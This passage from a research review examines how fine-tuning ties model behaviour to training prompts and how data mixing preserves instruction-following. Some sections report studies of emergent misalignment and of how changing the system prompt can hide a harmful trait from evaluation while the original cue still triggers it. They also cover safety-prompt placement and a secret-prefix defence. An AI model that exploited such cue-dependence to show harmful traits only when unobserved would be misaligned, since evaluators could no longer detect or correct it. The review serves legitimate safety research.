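*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a very different skill, producing random numbers that follow a distribution given in the prompt. The researchers trained 12 models on prompts from a single template and tested them on that template and three variants. Every model's worst result after training was better than its best result before training, and its scores varied less.

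The variants were mild, though. Two only added words around the original prompt, such as a sentence about the weather. The third restated the distribution in JSON, which was the hardest version for the smallest Qwen models. One fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B model had an error of 1.10 with JSON and between 0.53 and 0.73 with the other prompts. A smaller error also leaves less room for variation, so some of the added steadiness may simply reflect better performance.

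In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) emphasize that models trained to label table columns remain sensitive to the prompt's wording. Before training, the small FLAN-T5 Base model had an F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy) of 0.30 with one template, 0.23 with a plain paraphrase and 0.18 with a rambling version that told the model to choose a label "if you want to". Training on the first template raised scores, but other templates still often scored more than 4 points lower than the first. This sensitivity remained when all the weights of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, were updated, so it isn't specific to LoRA.

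A gap of 4 points matters to someone who might use either prompt, but it is much smaller than the 12 points between the best and worst templates for FLAN-T5 Base before training. Meng and colleagues' finding that sensitivity persists is therefore compatible with Choi's finding that it falls.

A broader comparison also links fine-tuning with steadiness. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 open models and looks inside the prediction as well as at the final answer. It splits a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. If a combination contributes $c$ under one template and $c'$ under another, the change is

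$$
\frac{|c - c'|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|c| + |c'|\right)}
$$

This measure is 0 when the contribution stays the same and 2 when it changes sign. Its average over the important combinations ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and was lower for almost every instruction-tuned or chat model than for its base model.

That result supports the idea that general fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to rewording, but it doesn't show the effect of training on one narrow task. Developers train released chat models on many kinds of request, often in several stages, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The internal contributions can also change a great deal while the answer stays the same, so a user might not notice the difference.

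In the same 50 models, putting one worked example in the prompt greatly reduced sensitivity, and for most models further examples helped less. This may help explain Choi's result, because some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be uncertainty about what the task is, which fine-tuning on 10,000 examples would also remove.

### How a learned behaviour gets tied to its training prompt

Choi's product-search experiment, unlike the passage-ranking one, included the training instructions in the test, so it shows how much of the gain was specific to them. Under forced choice, training on one instruction raised accuracy by 5.1 points with that instruction and by an average of 1.5 points with the other nine. For the second training instruction, the corresponding gains were 2.7 and 1.6 points (calculated from Choi's accuracies). The test set was small, but both results suggest that part of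 the improvement appears mainly under the training prompt.

Riché and Warncke studied much stronger cases. They count a trait as conditionalized if it becomes substantially weaker without the training pattern, even if it doesn't disappear, and the pattern can be unrelated to the trait. Their training prompts included the persona of a New York perfume designer and the remark that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise.

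Riché and Warncke came to the question through inoculation prompting, a technique for keeping a model from picking up an unwanted trait in its training data. During training, the developer prompts the model to show the trait, then removes the prompt before use. The developer hopes that the model will then show the trait only when asked, while the other things it learned carry over. Riché and Warncke suspected that a fixed prompt might also hold back what the developer wants to keep.

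In one experiment, researchers trained models on about 10,000 everyday requests with answers that displayed two traits, such as being in French and playful. In some runs, they put an irrelevant sentence before every training request. When they tested these models with a neutral prefix, some of the traits were weaker or absent. With no prefix, neither trait appeared. Training on more data of the same kind suppressed the traits further, making the behaviour more dependent on the prompt.

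Across the seven setups, irrelevant training prompts had a strong effect in this one and a moderate effect in four others, though usually not on every trait. One setup was inconclusive. In the remaining one, the model learned from school maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Irrelevant system prompts made these traits appear *more* often in ordinary conversation, while the traits almost always appeared on maths problems, whatever the training prompt. Riché and Warncke found the increase surprising. Even if the model tied the traits to maths problems instead of the system prompt, that would not explain the increase, because it would predict no effect in conversation.

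Even a change from one bland system prompt to another can weaken behaviour learned in training. Several of Riché and Warncke's setups involved emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. When tested with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", models trained with Qwen's default system prompt showed substantially less of this than models trained with the test prompt. Riché and Warncke add that even the markers around the system prompt can act as a cue. Some of the behaviour may therefore still disappear if a developer varies the system prompt in training and then leaves it out altogether.

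This fits the developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum that a fine-tuned model behaved as trained only with its original system prompt. A test that changes the system prompt can thus make a harmful trait seem gone when the right cue would still trigger it. Riché and Warncke used one random seed per condition and fairly weak models, so the size of any one effect is uncertain, but the same tendency in five of seven setups is hard to attribute to chance.

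Their results don't directly contradict Choi's, because the test prompts play different roles. Each of Choi's ten wordings is a request for a relevance judgement, which calls for the trained skill. A neutral prefix before an everyday question includes no request for French or playfulness, so the model has to show the trait unprompted, and the old prompt may be the only cue that training attached it to. Conditionalization in Riché and Warncke's sense is therefore a broader failure than prompt sensitivity, and a model can show a lot of one but little of the other.

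### What seems to decide the outcome

The variance formula explains why starting sensitivity matters. A model that does very badly with some wordings, as Qwen3-1.7B did, has more room to improve on them. Current large models are often less sensitive to begin with, so a developer who fine-tunes one shouldn't expect sensitivity to fall by 70%, and a gain that is uneven across wordings could even increase it. Mistral-7B shows that starting sensitivity alone doesn't predict the result.

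There is more consistent evidence that the distance between the training and test prompts affects how well a model handles rewording. Training on one wording should normally help with similar ones, because their gradients mostly point in similar directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measured the gradients for different wordings of the same tasks and found that their cosine similarities were consistently positive and fairly high, although averaging the gradients still reduced their size by about a fifth.

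Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained OLMo-2 models on facts written in fixed sentence patterns and then altered the prompts by different amounts:

| Model | Training wording | Synonyms, same sentence pattern | Paraphrase, new sentence pattern | Antonyms, same sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
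| OLMo-2 13B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Swapping in synonyms barely lowered the models' scores, while restructuring the sentence lowered the smallest model's score by 40 points and the largest model's by 10. All three models would have appeared robust in a test that only replaced words.

The last column suggests that models can be robust to rewording because they miss changes in meaning. With antonyms, the question no longer makes sense (one of Shaib and colleagues' examples is "Where is Paris undefined?"), yet the models gave the trained answer about as often as before. They didn't ignore the words altogether, since accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.24 when Shaib and colleagues filled the same sentence pattern with random words. This is the same hardwiring problem, in models that would score very well on a synonym test.

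Models trained with reinforcement learning on a single prompt format can also perform much worse when the prompt is reworded. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small, older models to act in text-based environments, including one with household tasks. Every prompt listed the goal, the possible actions and what the model could observe in the same format. Two Flan-T5 models reached success rates above 90% on the household tasks, up from at most 45% before training. When Aissi and colleagues paraphrased the same information in natural language, success fell by over 30%.

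Even after that fall, the models probably did better than they had before training, but the format still mattered a great deal. In the smallest model, the internal representations of different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while those of the same situation in different formats had a similarity of only 0.38. Training barely changed either figure. The model apparently learned the task while its representations still mostly encoded the format, which would explain why the skill transferred poorly.

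*PromptRL* (2026) describes a clearer deterioration after training, though in image generators. Before reinforcement learning, Stable Diffusion 3 did at least as well with paraphrased prompts as with the originals. After one form of reinforcement learning, it scored 0.92 with the original prompts and 0.81 with paraphrases on a benchmark of how well images match their descriptions. It is too early to blame reinforcement learning itself, because differences between the tasks may account for much of the contrast with Choi's classifiers. An agent choosing actions over many steps can fail because of one early mistake, and image generation differs from both agent tasks and classification.

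It may also matter whether the behaviour is new to the model. Riché and Warncke's models wouldn't normally have answered English questions in French, and that habit often remained tied to the training prompt. Qwen3-235B already answered in English when told to, and after training it did so even when told to use Spanish. But the random-number models don't fit a rule that new behaviours become conditionalized and old ones hardwired, because training greatly improved a skill they had been poor at and the improvement survived every rewording. Whether the later prompt asks for the behaviour seems to predict the result better, though this judgement rests on studies that differ in many other ways.

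A developer could test this by training one model on a behaviour it already shows and another on a new one, with the same irrelevant sentence in every training prompt, and then testing both with prompts that do and don't ask for the behaviour. None of these studies does this. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the task, a study would also need to train the same model on the same task with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and compare sensitivity before and after. None of them does this either.

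Two other gaps matter more for everyday use. Choi's largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the before-and-after results are weak evidence about the much larger models that many companies now use. Choi also didn't test the steadier models on a changed request, so part of the fall from 0.0905 to 0.0265 might have occurred only because Qwen3-1.7B had stopped responding to the instruction.

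## Can the choice of training prompts keep a model responsive?

There is fairly good evidence that varying the wording of the training prompt makes a fine-tuned model more robust to rewording. But the model may still not follow a changed instruction, because if an input has the same answer under every wording, the model can fit the training data perfectly without using the instruction.

### Many wordings with the same answer

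PAFT, a method proposed by Wei and colleagues, varies only the instruction and keeps the inputs and answers the same. Ten language models write a pool of instructions for the task, which are split randomly into 400 for training and 50 for testing. During training, the program draws an instruction at random, uses it for a few steps, and then draws another.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. These are the averages over five tests, with the standard deviation taken across the 50 unseen prompts:

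| Training | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt chosen by an optimisation method | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| PAFT | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

The PAFT figures are from training with a new prompt every four steps. Wei and colleagues' headline figures use the best setting for each test, which makes little difference. In most cases about ten good prompts were enough, and adding more helped only slightly, so a developer could write the whole pool by hand.

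The same ten models wrote the training and test prompts, so the result is weaker evidence of how the PAFT models would handle a prompt typed by a hurried customer. The PAFT models also finished the tests in about an hour on average, compared with nearly five hours for the models trained on a human-written prompt, because they wrote fewer tokens. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of the task. But training on hundreds of wordings paired with the same kind of short answer may also have taught the model to answer briefly whatever the prompt, as in format specialization. All 50 test prompts ask for the trained task, so the results fit either explanation.

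Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, work on the model's internal representations as well as its answers. They give each training example a copy with a differently worded instruction, and add a second loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,\,h_j^-)/\tau}}
$$

Here $h$ is the model's representation of the original example, $h^+$ is its representation of the reworded copy, and the $h_j^-$ are its representations of other examples. $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training moves the representations of the two wordings closer together and those of the other examples further away.

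They used this loss to train Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on 25 datasets, and compared the result with ordinary training on the same data. Average accuracy on ten language-understanding datasets was 4.4 points higher when a program had swapped words in the instruction for similar ones, but only 1.5 points higher when the instruction was a paraphrase. The smaller gain on paraphrases is a little surprising, since the altered instructions used in training were themselves paraphrases. The model trained on many tasks, so the gain from using this loss on a single task could be quite different.

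The method pushes away examples that have the same instruction as the original but a different input and answer, rather than examples with a different instruction. A representation that encodes only the input would therefore satisfy the loss. Yan and colleagues also tried examples from other tasks, but the model already distinguished those easily, and robustness hardly improved. A version meant to improve instruction-following would keep the same input, such as a film review, and change what the instruction asks for.

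Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested a cruder form of variation by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words in the instructions while leaving the answers unchanged. They instruction-tuned four base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples, varying the share of damaged instructions from 0% to 100%.

Training on damaged instructions brought small and uneven benefits. When every MMLU test instruction was damaged, Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.8% after training on damaged instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. Qwen2.5 7B gained more on BIG-Bench Hard, from 50.6% with clean training to 54.8% when half of the training instructions were damaged. But it had scored 54.9% before instruction tuning, so the damaged instructions only prevented a loss that clean training had caused. These test prompts also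 included worked examples, which a model can often use to identify the task even when the instruction is damaged.

Alajrami and colleagues also shuffled the words within every training instruction. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on ordinary benchmarks after this training as after training on intact instructions, and slightly better on some. The researchers suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the input.

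That helps people who make typing errors, but it raises a concern about whether the model will follow instructions. One of the training instructions asks for a paragraph in a "shorter, easier to understand form". In the damaged version, "shorter" has become "new", but the answer is still the shortened paragraph, so the model is learning to shorten text when the prompt no longer asks for it. Paraphrasing the instruction instead would keep it consistent with the answer.

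### Choosing one wording carefully

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, keep a single training prompt but choose it more carefully. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen3-8B on one task and then on a second, using either the second task's original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of similar length. The choice of instruction made almost no difference to performance on the second task.

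The effects on other tasks were very different. In one experiment with the Llama model, two of the instructions asked for a summary of an Amazon review. Compared with the original wording, one lowered the score on the earlier task by 65% and the other raised it by 91%. Scores on a task that the model had never trained on moved in the same directions. These are relative changes, which can look large when the starting score is low, but the pattern appeared across many combinations of tasks. Wordings that protected one unrelated task usually protected others too.

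The best predictor of a good wording was the model's loss on the new task before training on it. If the model already found the right answers fairly probable under a given wording, training with that wording did less damage elsewhere. This leads to a simple method, State-Adaptive Prompt Optimization (SAPO):

1. Before each new task, have a language model write about 20 paraphrases of the instruction.
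2. Calculate the current model's loss on a sample of the training data with each paraphrase.
3. Train with the paraphrase that gives the lowest loss.

Shi, Chen and colleagues found that when a prompt's loss was lower, the gradients for the new task and for other tasks pointed in more similar directions. Choosing low-loss prompts is also consistent with the limit Prashant and colleagues derived on how much each training step can harm older abilities, because that limit is lower when the loss is lower.

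The gains were much smaller than the Amazon example suggests. Over sequences of five or six tasks, adding SAPO to a standard LoRA method raised Qwen3-8B's final average score by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Choosing the wording with the highest loss lowered the score by 1.1 and 1.4 points on the two sequences where this was tested. The choice of wording therefore has a modest effect, but it takes so little work that it is probably still worth making.

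SAPO protects performance on other tasks, each tested with its usual instruction. This performance is closer to general instruction-following than to either of the other properties, though it isn't measured with a test like IFEval. The SAPO evaluation uses the same wording for the new task as in training, so the results don't show whether the model handles rewording. The wording that limits forgetting may not be the best for robustness. Shi, Chen and colleagues suspect that low-loss prompts work because they spell out more of the task, but Choi found that Qwen3-8B was more sensitive to rewording after training with a long, strict instruction than with a short one.

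### Keeping an instruction out of training

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which instruction the model must still obey, such as a safety prompt, a system prompt that reminds a chat model to avoid harmful answers. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards was safer than training with it, although the usual advice is to train with the prompt that the model will have in use.

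They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful, and then gave the model 400 direct requests for harmful help. GPT-4 rated the answers, and the table shows how many received the highest harmfulness rating.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
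| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Training and deploying with the safety prompt gave the worst result for safety. Leaving it out of training cut harmful answers from 18.1% to 1.1%, but also lowered the maths score by 3.5 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 4.5%, and the maths score fell by less than a point. Results for Mistral-7B and two other training datasets were in the same direction.

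One plausible explanation is that training could weaken the model's response to the safety prompt without raising the loss, because the prompt never affected the right answer to a maths problem. The same was true of the flag in the earlier regression example. But the table also suggests some conditionalization, because the model trained with the safety prompt became safer when Lyu and colleagues removed it. Some of the model's new willingness to comply must have depended on seeing the training prompt. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of why the strategy works is quite limited.

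Changing the prompt after fine-tuning isn't enough by itself to preserve safety. A model fine-tuned with one safety prompt and deployed with a different one still lost a noticeable amount of safety. It seems to matter that the training prompt contains no safety instruction.

They also tried adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the maths data. This nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but worked less well on 100 harmful requests disguised as maths problems. A model trained and deployed with the safety prompt still gave harmful answers to 12% of these, compared with 4% when the prompt was used only in deployment. The difference is eight requests in a single run, so it is only suggestive.

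These are old models, and evidence from newer ones is thin. The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* still lists the strategy as a defence but relies on the original finding. It also describes a method that uses conditionalization on purpose. A company that offers fine-tuning puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before some safety examples, adds these to the customer's data, and later puts the same prefix before every user's message. This works only while the company controls the prompt, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

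Experiments on other behaviours show a similar pattern. According to *Research note on window shifting training*, a training prefix that pushes towards a behaviour makes the model show less of it later, while a prefix that pushes away from it has the opposite effect. Inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*, relies on the first of these effects. A safety prompt pushes away from compliance, so training a model to comply with requests under that prompt should make it more compliant later, as Lyu and colleagues found. The conditionalization that Riché and Warncke found may again explain part of this. The research note also reports that changing the prefix in this way degraded instruction-following.

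### Examples whose answer depends on the instruction

None of these methods trains the model to distinguish a new request from a rewording of the same one. To do that, the training data needs examples in which changing the instruction changes the correct answer.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the film-review examples ask for the opposite label and have the reversed answer. If nothing in a review gives away which request comes with it, a model that ignores the instruction has to guess. The lowest average loss it can reach is

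$$
-q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)
$$

This loss is 0.69 when half the examples are reversed, 0.20 when 5% are, and 0.06 when 1% are. A model that uses the instruction can get close to zero. With paraphrases alone, $q$ is zero and ignoring the instruction adds no loss. So even a small share of contrasting examples creates an error that training can correct, although we can't tell from this calculation how widely the model will apply what it learns.

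The review should not reveal which instruction comes with it. If the developer reversed the labels only for reviews of horror films, the model could learn to reverse labels for horror films and ignore the instruction. The safest design pairs the same review with both instructions. *CAST* (2025) applies this idea to robots by adding new instructions and matching actions for situations already in the training data, so that the robot can no longer work out what to do just from what it sees.

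The language-tag experiments with Qwen3-235B fit this reasoning, since varied tags kept the model obedient only when they changed most of each answer.

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on an ordinary task, machine translation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences, then asked it for translations with a formal or informal tone, or with the grammatical gender opposite to the one the source suggested. These requests keep the trained task but change the correct answer.

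Translation quality rose slightly, from 86.0 to 87.0 on a standard measure, so the training would have looked successful if only translation had been tested. But the model became worse at following the extra requests. In one example that asked for a formal tone, it used the formal "usted" before fine-tuning and the informal "contigo" afterward.

Protecting the model's general abilities wasn't enough to keep it responsive to requests about formality and gender. One method penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for general tasks. It limited the drop on general benchmarks to 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 for standard fine-tuning, but its scores for formality and gender control were still close to those of standard fine-tuning. Of the methods that Scholz and colleagues tried at this scale, only adding examples of the same kinds of request to the training data kept the model following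 them.

Even then, the benefit didn't carry over to new prompts for the same kind of request. Formality examples also didn't consistently help with gender, or gender examples with formality. The model seems to have tied what it learned to the wording of the added examples, another case of conditionalization. An obvious next step would be to write each contrasting instruction in many ways, so that the model learns which differences matter and which don't. None of these studies compares paraphrases, contrasting instructions and a combination of the two on the same task, so it isn't known whether this would work.

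The amount of contrasting data needed probably depends on the initial model. Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models, without any task fine-tuning, to pick a wrong option in reading-comprehension questions. Among the questions each model could answer correctly when asked to, the model with 0.8 billion parameters still picked the right option 96% of the time, compared with only 4% for the model with 27 billion. A very small model would have to learn to follow such instructions from the contrasting examples, while a larger one would only need them to retain that ability.

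Ten rewordings of the booking instruction would probably not have helped the restaurant developer's model ask for an email address when told to. A more promising dataset would include some conversations in which the prompt tells the model to ask for an email address and it does, and similar ones with neither the instruction nor the question. Even then, the translation results suggest that the model might not ask for a phone number when told to.

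## How much general instruction data should be mixed in, and what does it cost the task?

Contrasting examples protect only the requests that a developer anticipates, so developers usually mix general instruction data into the task data to protect the rest. In one well-documented experiment, a 30% share of general data restored most of the lost general instruction-following but moderately reduced task performance. The best share varies a lot between studies, and almost all of them measure performance on general benchmarks rather than robustness to rewording or obedience to a changed instruction.

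### Replacing task examples or adding to them

Let $a$ be the share of general examples in the training data. The combined loss is then

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{general}}(\theta)
$$

where each term on the right is the average loss on one kind of example. With $a = 0$ this is ordinary task fine-tuning. The second term makes it costly for training to change the weights in ways that spoil the model's answers to general requests.

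The formula doesn't include the total amount of data. A developer with 10,000 task examples can reach a given share $a$ of general data either by replacing some of the task examples, which keeps the total at 10,000, or by keeping them all and adding general ones, which multiplies the amount of training by $1/(1-a)$.

| Share of general data | Replacing: task + general | Adding: task + general |
|---|---|---|
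| 10% | 9,000 + 1,000 | 10,000 + 1,111 |
| 30% | 7,000 + 3,000 | 10,000 + 4,286 |
| 50% | 5,000 + 5,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 + 9,000 | 10,000 + 90,000 |

If the task score falls when general examples replace task examples, the cause may be that the model saw too few task examples. To check, the developer would have to train another model on the smaller task set alone. Adding general examples to the full task set avoids this problem, but it lengthens training, which can also change the scores. Adding is usually the more relevant design for a developer who has already paid for the task data.

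Answer length also affects the balance between general and task data. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, general answers were about eleven times as long as factual ones, so about 92% of the answer tokens in a one-to-one mix would be general. Unless the developer corrected for this, a training tool that averages the loss over tokens would in effect set $a$ to 0.92 instead of 0.5.

### The price of a regained IFEval point

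Thinking Machines published the clearest example of this trade-off in October 2025. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions well, so it trained Qwen3-8B on different mixes of documents and chat data. The chat prompts came from Tulu 3, an open collection of instruction data, and Qwen3-8B itself generated the answers. The company tested knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction-following with IFEval.

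| Training | Internal knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |

Training on documents alone raised the model's knowledge score by 25 points and lowered its IFEval score by 40. With 30% chat data, the model kept 34 of those 40 IFEval points, but its knowledge score was 7 points lower than with documents alone. Most developers would probably accept losing about 0.2 points of knowledge for each IFEval point kept.

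That is an average over the first 34 points, and the remaining 6 were much harder to get. The IFEval score fell during training with every mixture, even when the data was all chat, and recovered only partly as the learning rate declined. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its instruction-following. A separate training stage afterwards did better than any ratio, with 41% on knowledge and 83% on IFEval.

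Thinking Machines doesn't say whether the total amount of data stayed the same across the mixtures. If it did, the model with 30% chat data was trained on 30% less document text, and its knowledge gain was 28% smaller (18 points instead of 25). The reduction in document text could then explain the entire difference, and adding chat data without removing documents might have reduced the knowledge gain very little.

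Shi and colleagues got a similar result with one general example for every task example. Their models learned as much of the factual material as with standard fine-tuning, while the average drop in general benchmark scores shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4. No benchmark score, including IFEval's, fell by more than 3 points on average. However, the initial model had written the answers in the general examples, and the result was worse with the dataset's own answers, so the ratio explains only part of the improvement.

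### Small shares and training order in earlier work

The idea that a tiny amount of old data is enough goes back at least to Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They started from T0, an early instruction-tuned model, and taught it new tasks such as writing haikus. For each new task $i$, they added a fraction $r$ of every earlier dataset to the new data:

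$$
D_i^{\,r} = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j<i} r D_j
$$

The model learned each of three new tasks equally well with $r = 0$, 0.25% and 1%. Without old data, its accuracy collapsed on 12 datasets that T0 had never trained on, but with 0.25% it stayed almost constant. The old data included none of those 12 datasets, so replaying it preserved accuracy on more than the tasks it contained. With $r$ at 1%, the 11-billion-parameter version learned eight tasks one after another, and its accuracy on the 12 datasets fell only from 65.6% to 64.4%.

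The 1% is a fraction of the old data, not of the mixture. T0's training covered 50 datasets, and Scialom and colleagues counted each as 100,000 examples. If they drew 1% from every dataset, as their formula implies, the model was trained on 50,000 old examples alongside up to 100,000 new ones. In the mixture formula, $a$ was then at least a third, and even $r = 0.25\%$ corresponds to an $a$ of at least 11%.

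T0 also had an advantage over Qwen3-8B because the researchers could replay the data that had taught it to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B learned some of its instruction-following through reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines had to use a substitute for the original data. T0's 12 test datasets also require much less control over the form of an answer than IFEval does, since they involve tasks such as choosing the right ending for a sentence.

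Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, argue that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio. They trained LLaMA base models on maths, code and general conversations, and measured general ability with MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 rates a model's answers. Most of the improvement on MT-Bench came from roughly the first thousand conversations. With only about 1,500 conversations, the rating hardly changed as they added more maths and code. They kept one kind of data fixed while adding the other, so their results are consistent with the finding that replacing task data can lower task scores.

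Mixing in 1,500 general examples may not always be enough. Dong and colleagues trained base models, which were acquiring general ability, rather than chat models, which already have it and could lose it. MT-Bench scores may also level off sooner than IFEval scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that models trained on a full instruction dataset did consistently better on IFEval than models trained on selected subsets, even though selection helped on other benchmarks.

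The order of training mattered a great deal in the same LLaMA experiments:

| Training data and order | 7B: maths | 7B: MT-Bench | 13B: maths | 13B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 11.1% | 5.88 | 14.0% | 6.13 |
| Maths only | 49.1% | 2.53 | 51.4% | 2.54 |
| Everything mixed together | 47.5% | 5.76 | 50.9% | 5.73 |
| Maths and code, then conversations | 32.6% | 6.02 | 40.5% | 5.93 |
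| The same, with 1/256 of the maths and code repeated in the second stage | 41.9% | 6.08 | 46.5% | 6.03 |

Mixing everything lowered the maths score by less than 2 points compared with training on maths alone. Leaving the conversations until last gave a slightly better MT-Bench rating but lowered the maths score by 11 to 17 points. Dong and colleagues recovered more than half of that loss by repeating a tiny fraction of the task data in the second stage. So it's worth keeping some task examples in any final round of general data meant to repair a fine-tuned model.

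### When general data helps the task

Mixing in general data can improve performance on the task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a fixed set of web-navigation demonstrations. The model reached 32.9% accuracy with the demonstrations alone, and adding general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%. Adding general data helped more than adding demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset.

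More training steps could explain some of that gain, but Kotha and Liang found a similar effect in small models with the total number of steps held fixed. They mixed general web text into training on 4 million tokens of task data. This helped as much as having 1.87 times the task data for instruction-following, 1.49 times for maths and 1.09 times for code. The benefit disappeared when the models had already seen most of the task data earlier in training. One of their explanations is that a model overfits to a small dataset, and general data limits this. A developer with a few hundred examples of an unfamiliar task should therefore expect more benefit than one with plenty of examples of a common task.

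*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also describes a U-shaped relationship, in which some pretraining text lowers the loss on new task examples and too much raises it. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) reports that accuracy on maths problems peaked with twice as much new data as old ($a = 1/3$) and dropped with four times as much, so in that case too little old data hurt the task itself.

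In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) calculated that the best share of general instructions was much higher, at 67.7%, for a model meant only for medical questions. With the same total of 10 million tokens, this mixture gave an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 76.4% for medical data alone. The 0.4-point difference is weak evidence that the general data helped, but the researchers could replace two thirds of the medical data without any visible loss.

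Other developers did face a trade-off. *EVE* (2026), for example, adapted a 24-billion-parameter model to Earth science and reports that more specialist data improved specialist scores but weakened tool use and structured reasoning. The developers trained ten models on different mixtures and averaged their weights rather than settling on one ratio.

### Choosing the mixture

Trying every ratio is expensive, so several teams have looked for ways to predict a good one. Li and colleagues do this by fitting a formula to a few small training runs. If $N$ is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ the number from one kind of data, such as maths, the loss on that kind is approximately

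$$
L_i \approx C_i \left( N_i + k_i (N - N_i)^{\alpha_i} \right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i
$$

The term with $k_i$ converts all the other data into an equivalent amount of data of kind $i$. $E_i$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and the remaining constants control how fast the loss falls. A program finds the shares that minimise the total loss for a given budget. The resulting mixtures came within 0.66% of the best perplexity (a measure based on the loss) the researchers found by trying 21 mixtures directly.

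With the fitted constants, 1.32 million tokens of maths and code lower the predicted loss on general instructions only as much as about 340 tokens of general data. Because the constants are positive, adding other data while keeping $N_i$ fixed never raises the predicted loss. The formula therefore can't represent the kind of damage that task training did to IFEval scores in Thinking Machines' experiment.

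A mixture that lowers the loss can also make a model worse at following instructions. When Li and colleagues reweighted the Tulu 3 data for Llama 3.1 70B, the model's perplexity on examples with precise instructions improved from 2.17 to 2.06, but its IFEval score fell from 65.3% to 51.2%. They suspect overfitting, because the reweighted mixture repeated the precise-instruction examples many times. A developer who picks a mixture by validation loss should still test the model on IFEval.

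Another approach is to adjust the shares during training. *ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025) makes each task's share trainable. After each update, it measures the loss on held-out examples of every task and shifts the shares in the direction that would reduce the worst losses. On three small models with three budgets each, ADAPT had the best average score in four cases and a simple fixed mixture did in five, usually by 0.3 points or less. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) trains a controller on a small model to choose what to replay, then uses the same controller to train a larger model.

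These methods mostly treat each kind of data as helpful or redundant, but some kinds do harm. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, generated eight types of exercise from the same neuroscience papers and trained models on many combinations of them, always with 6,000 examples in total. They then modelled accuracy on a type $T$ that was missing from the training data as

$$
y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S
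$$

where $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture $M$ includes type $S$ and 0 otherwise. A negative $\beta_{S \to T}$ means that including $S$ makes the model worse at $T$.

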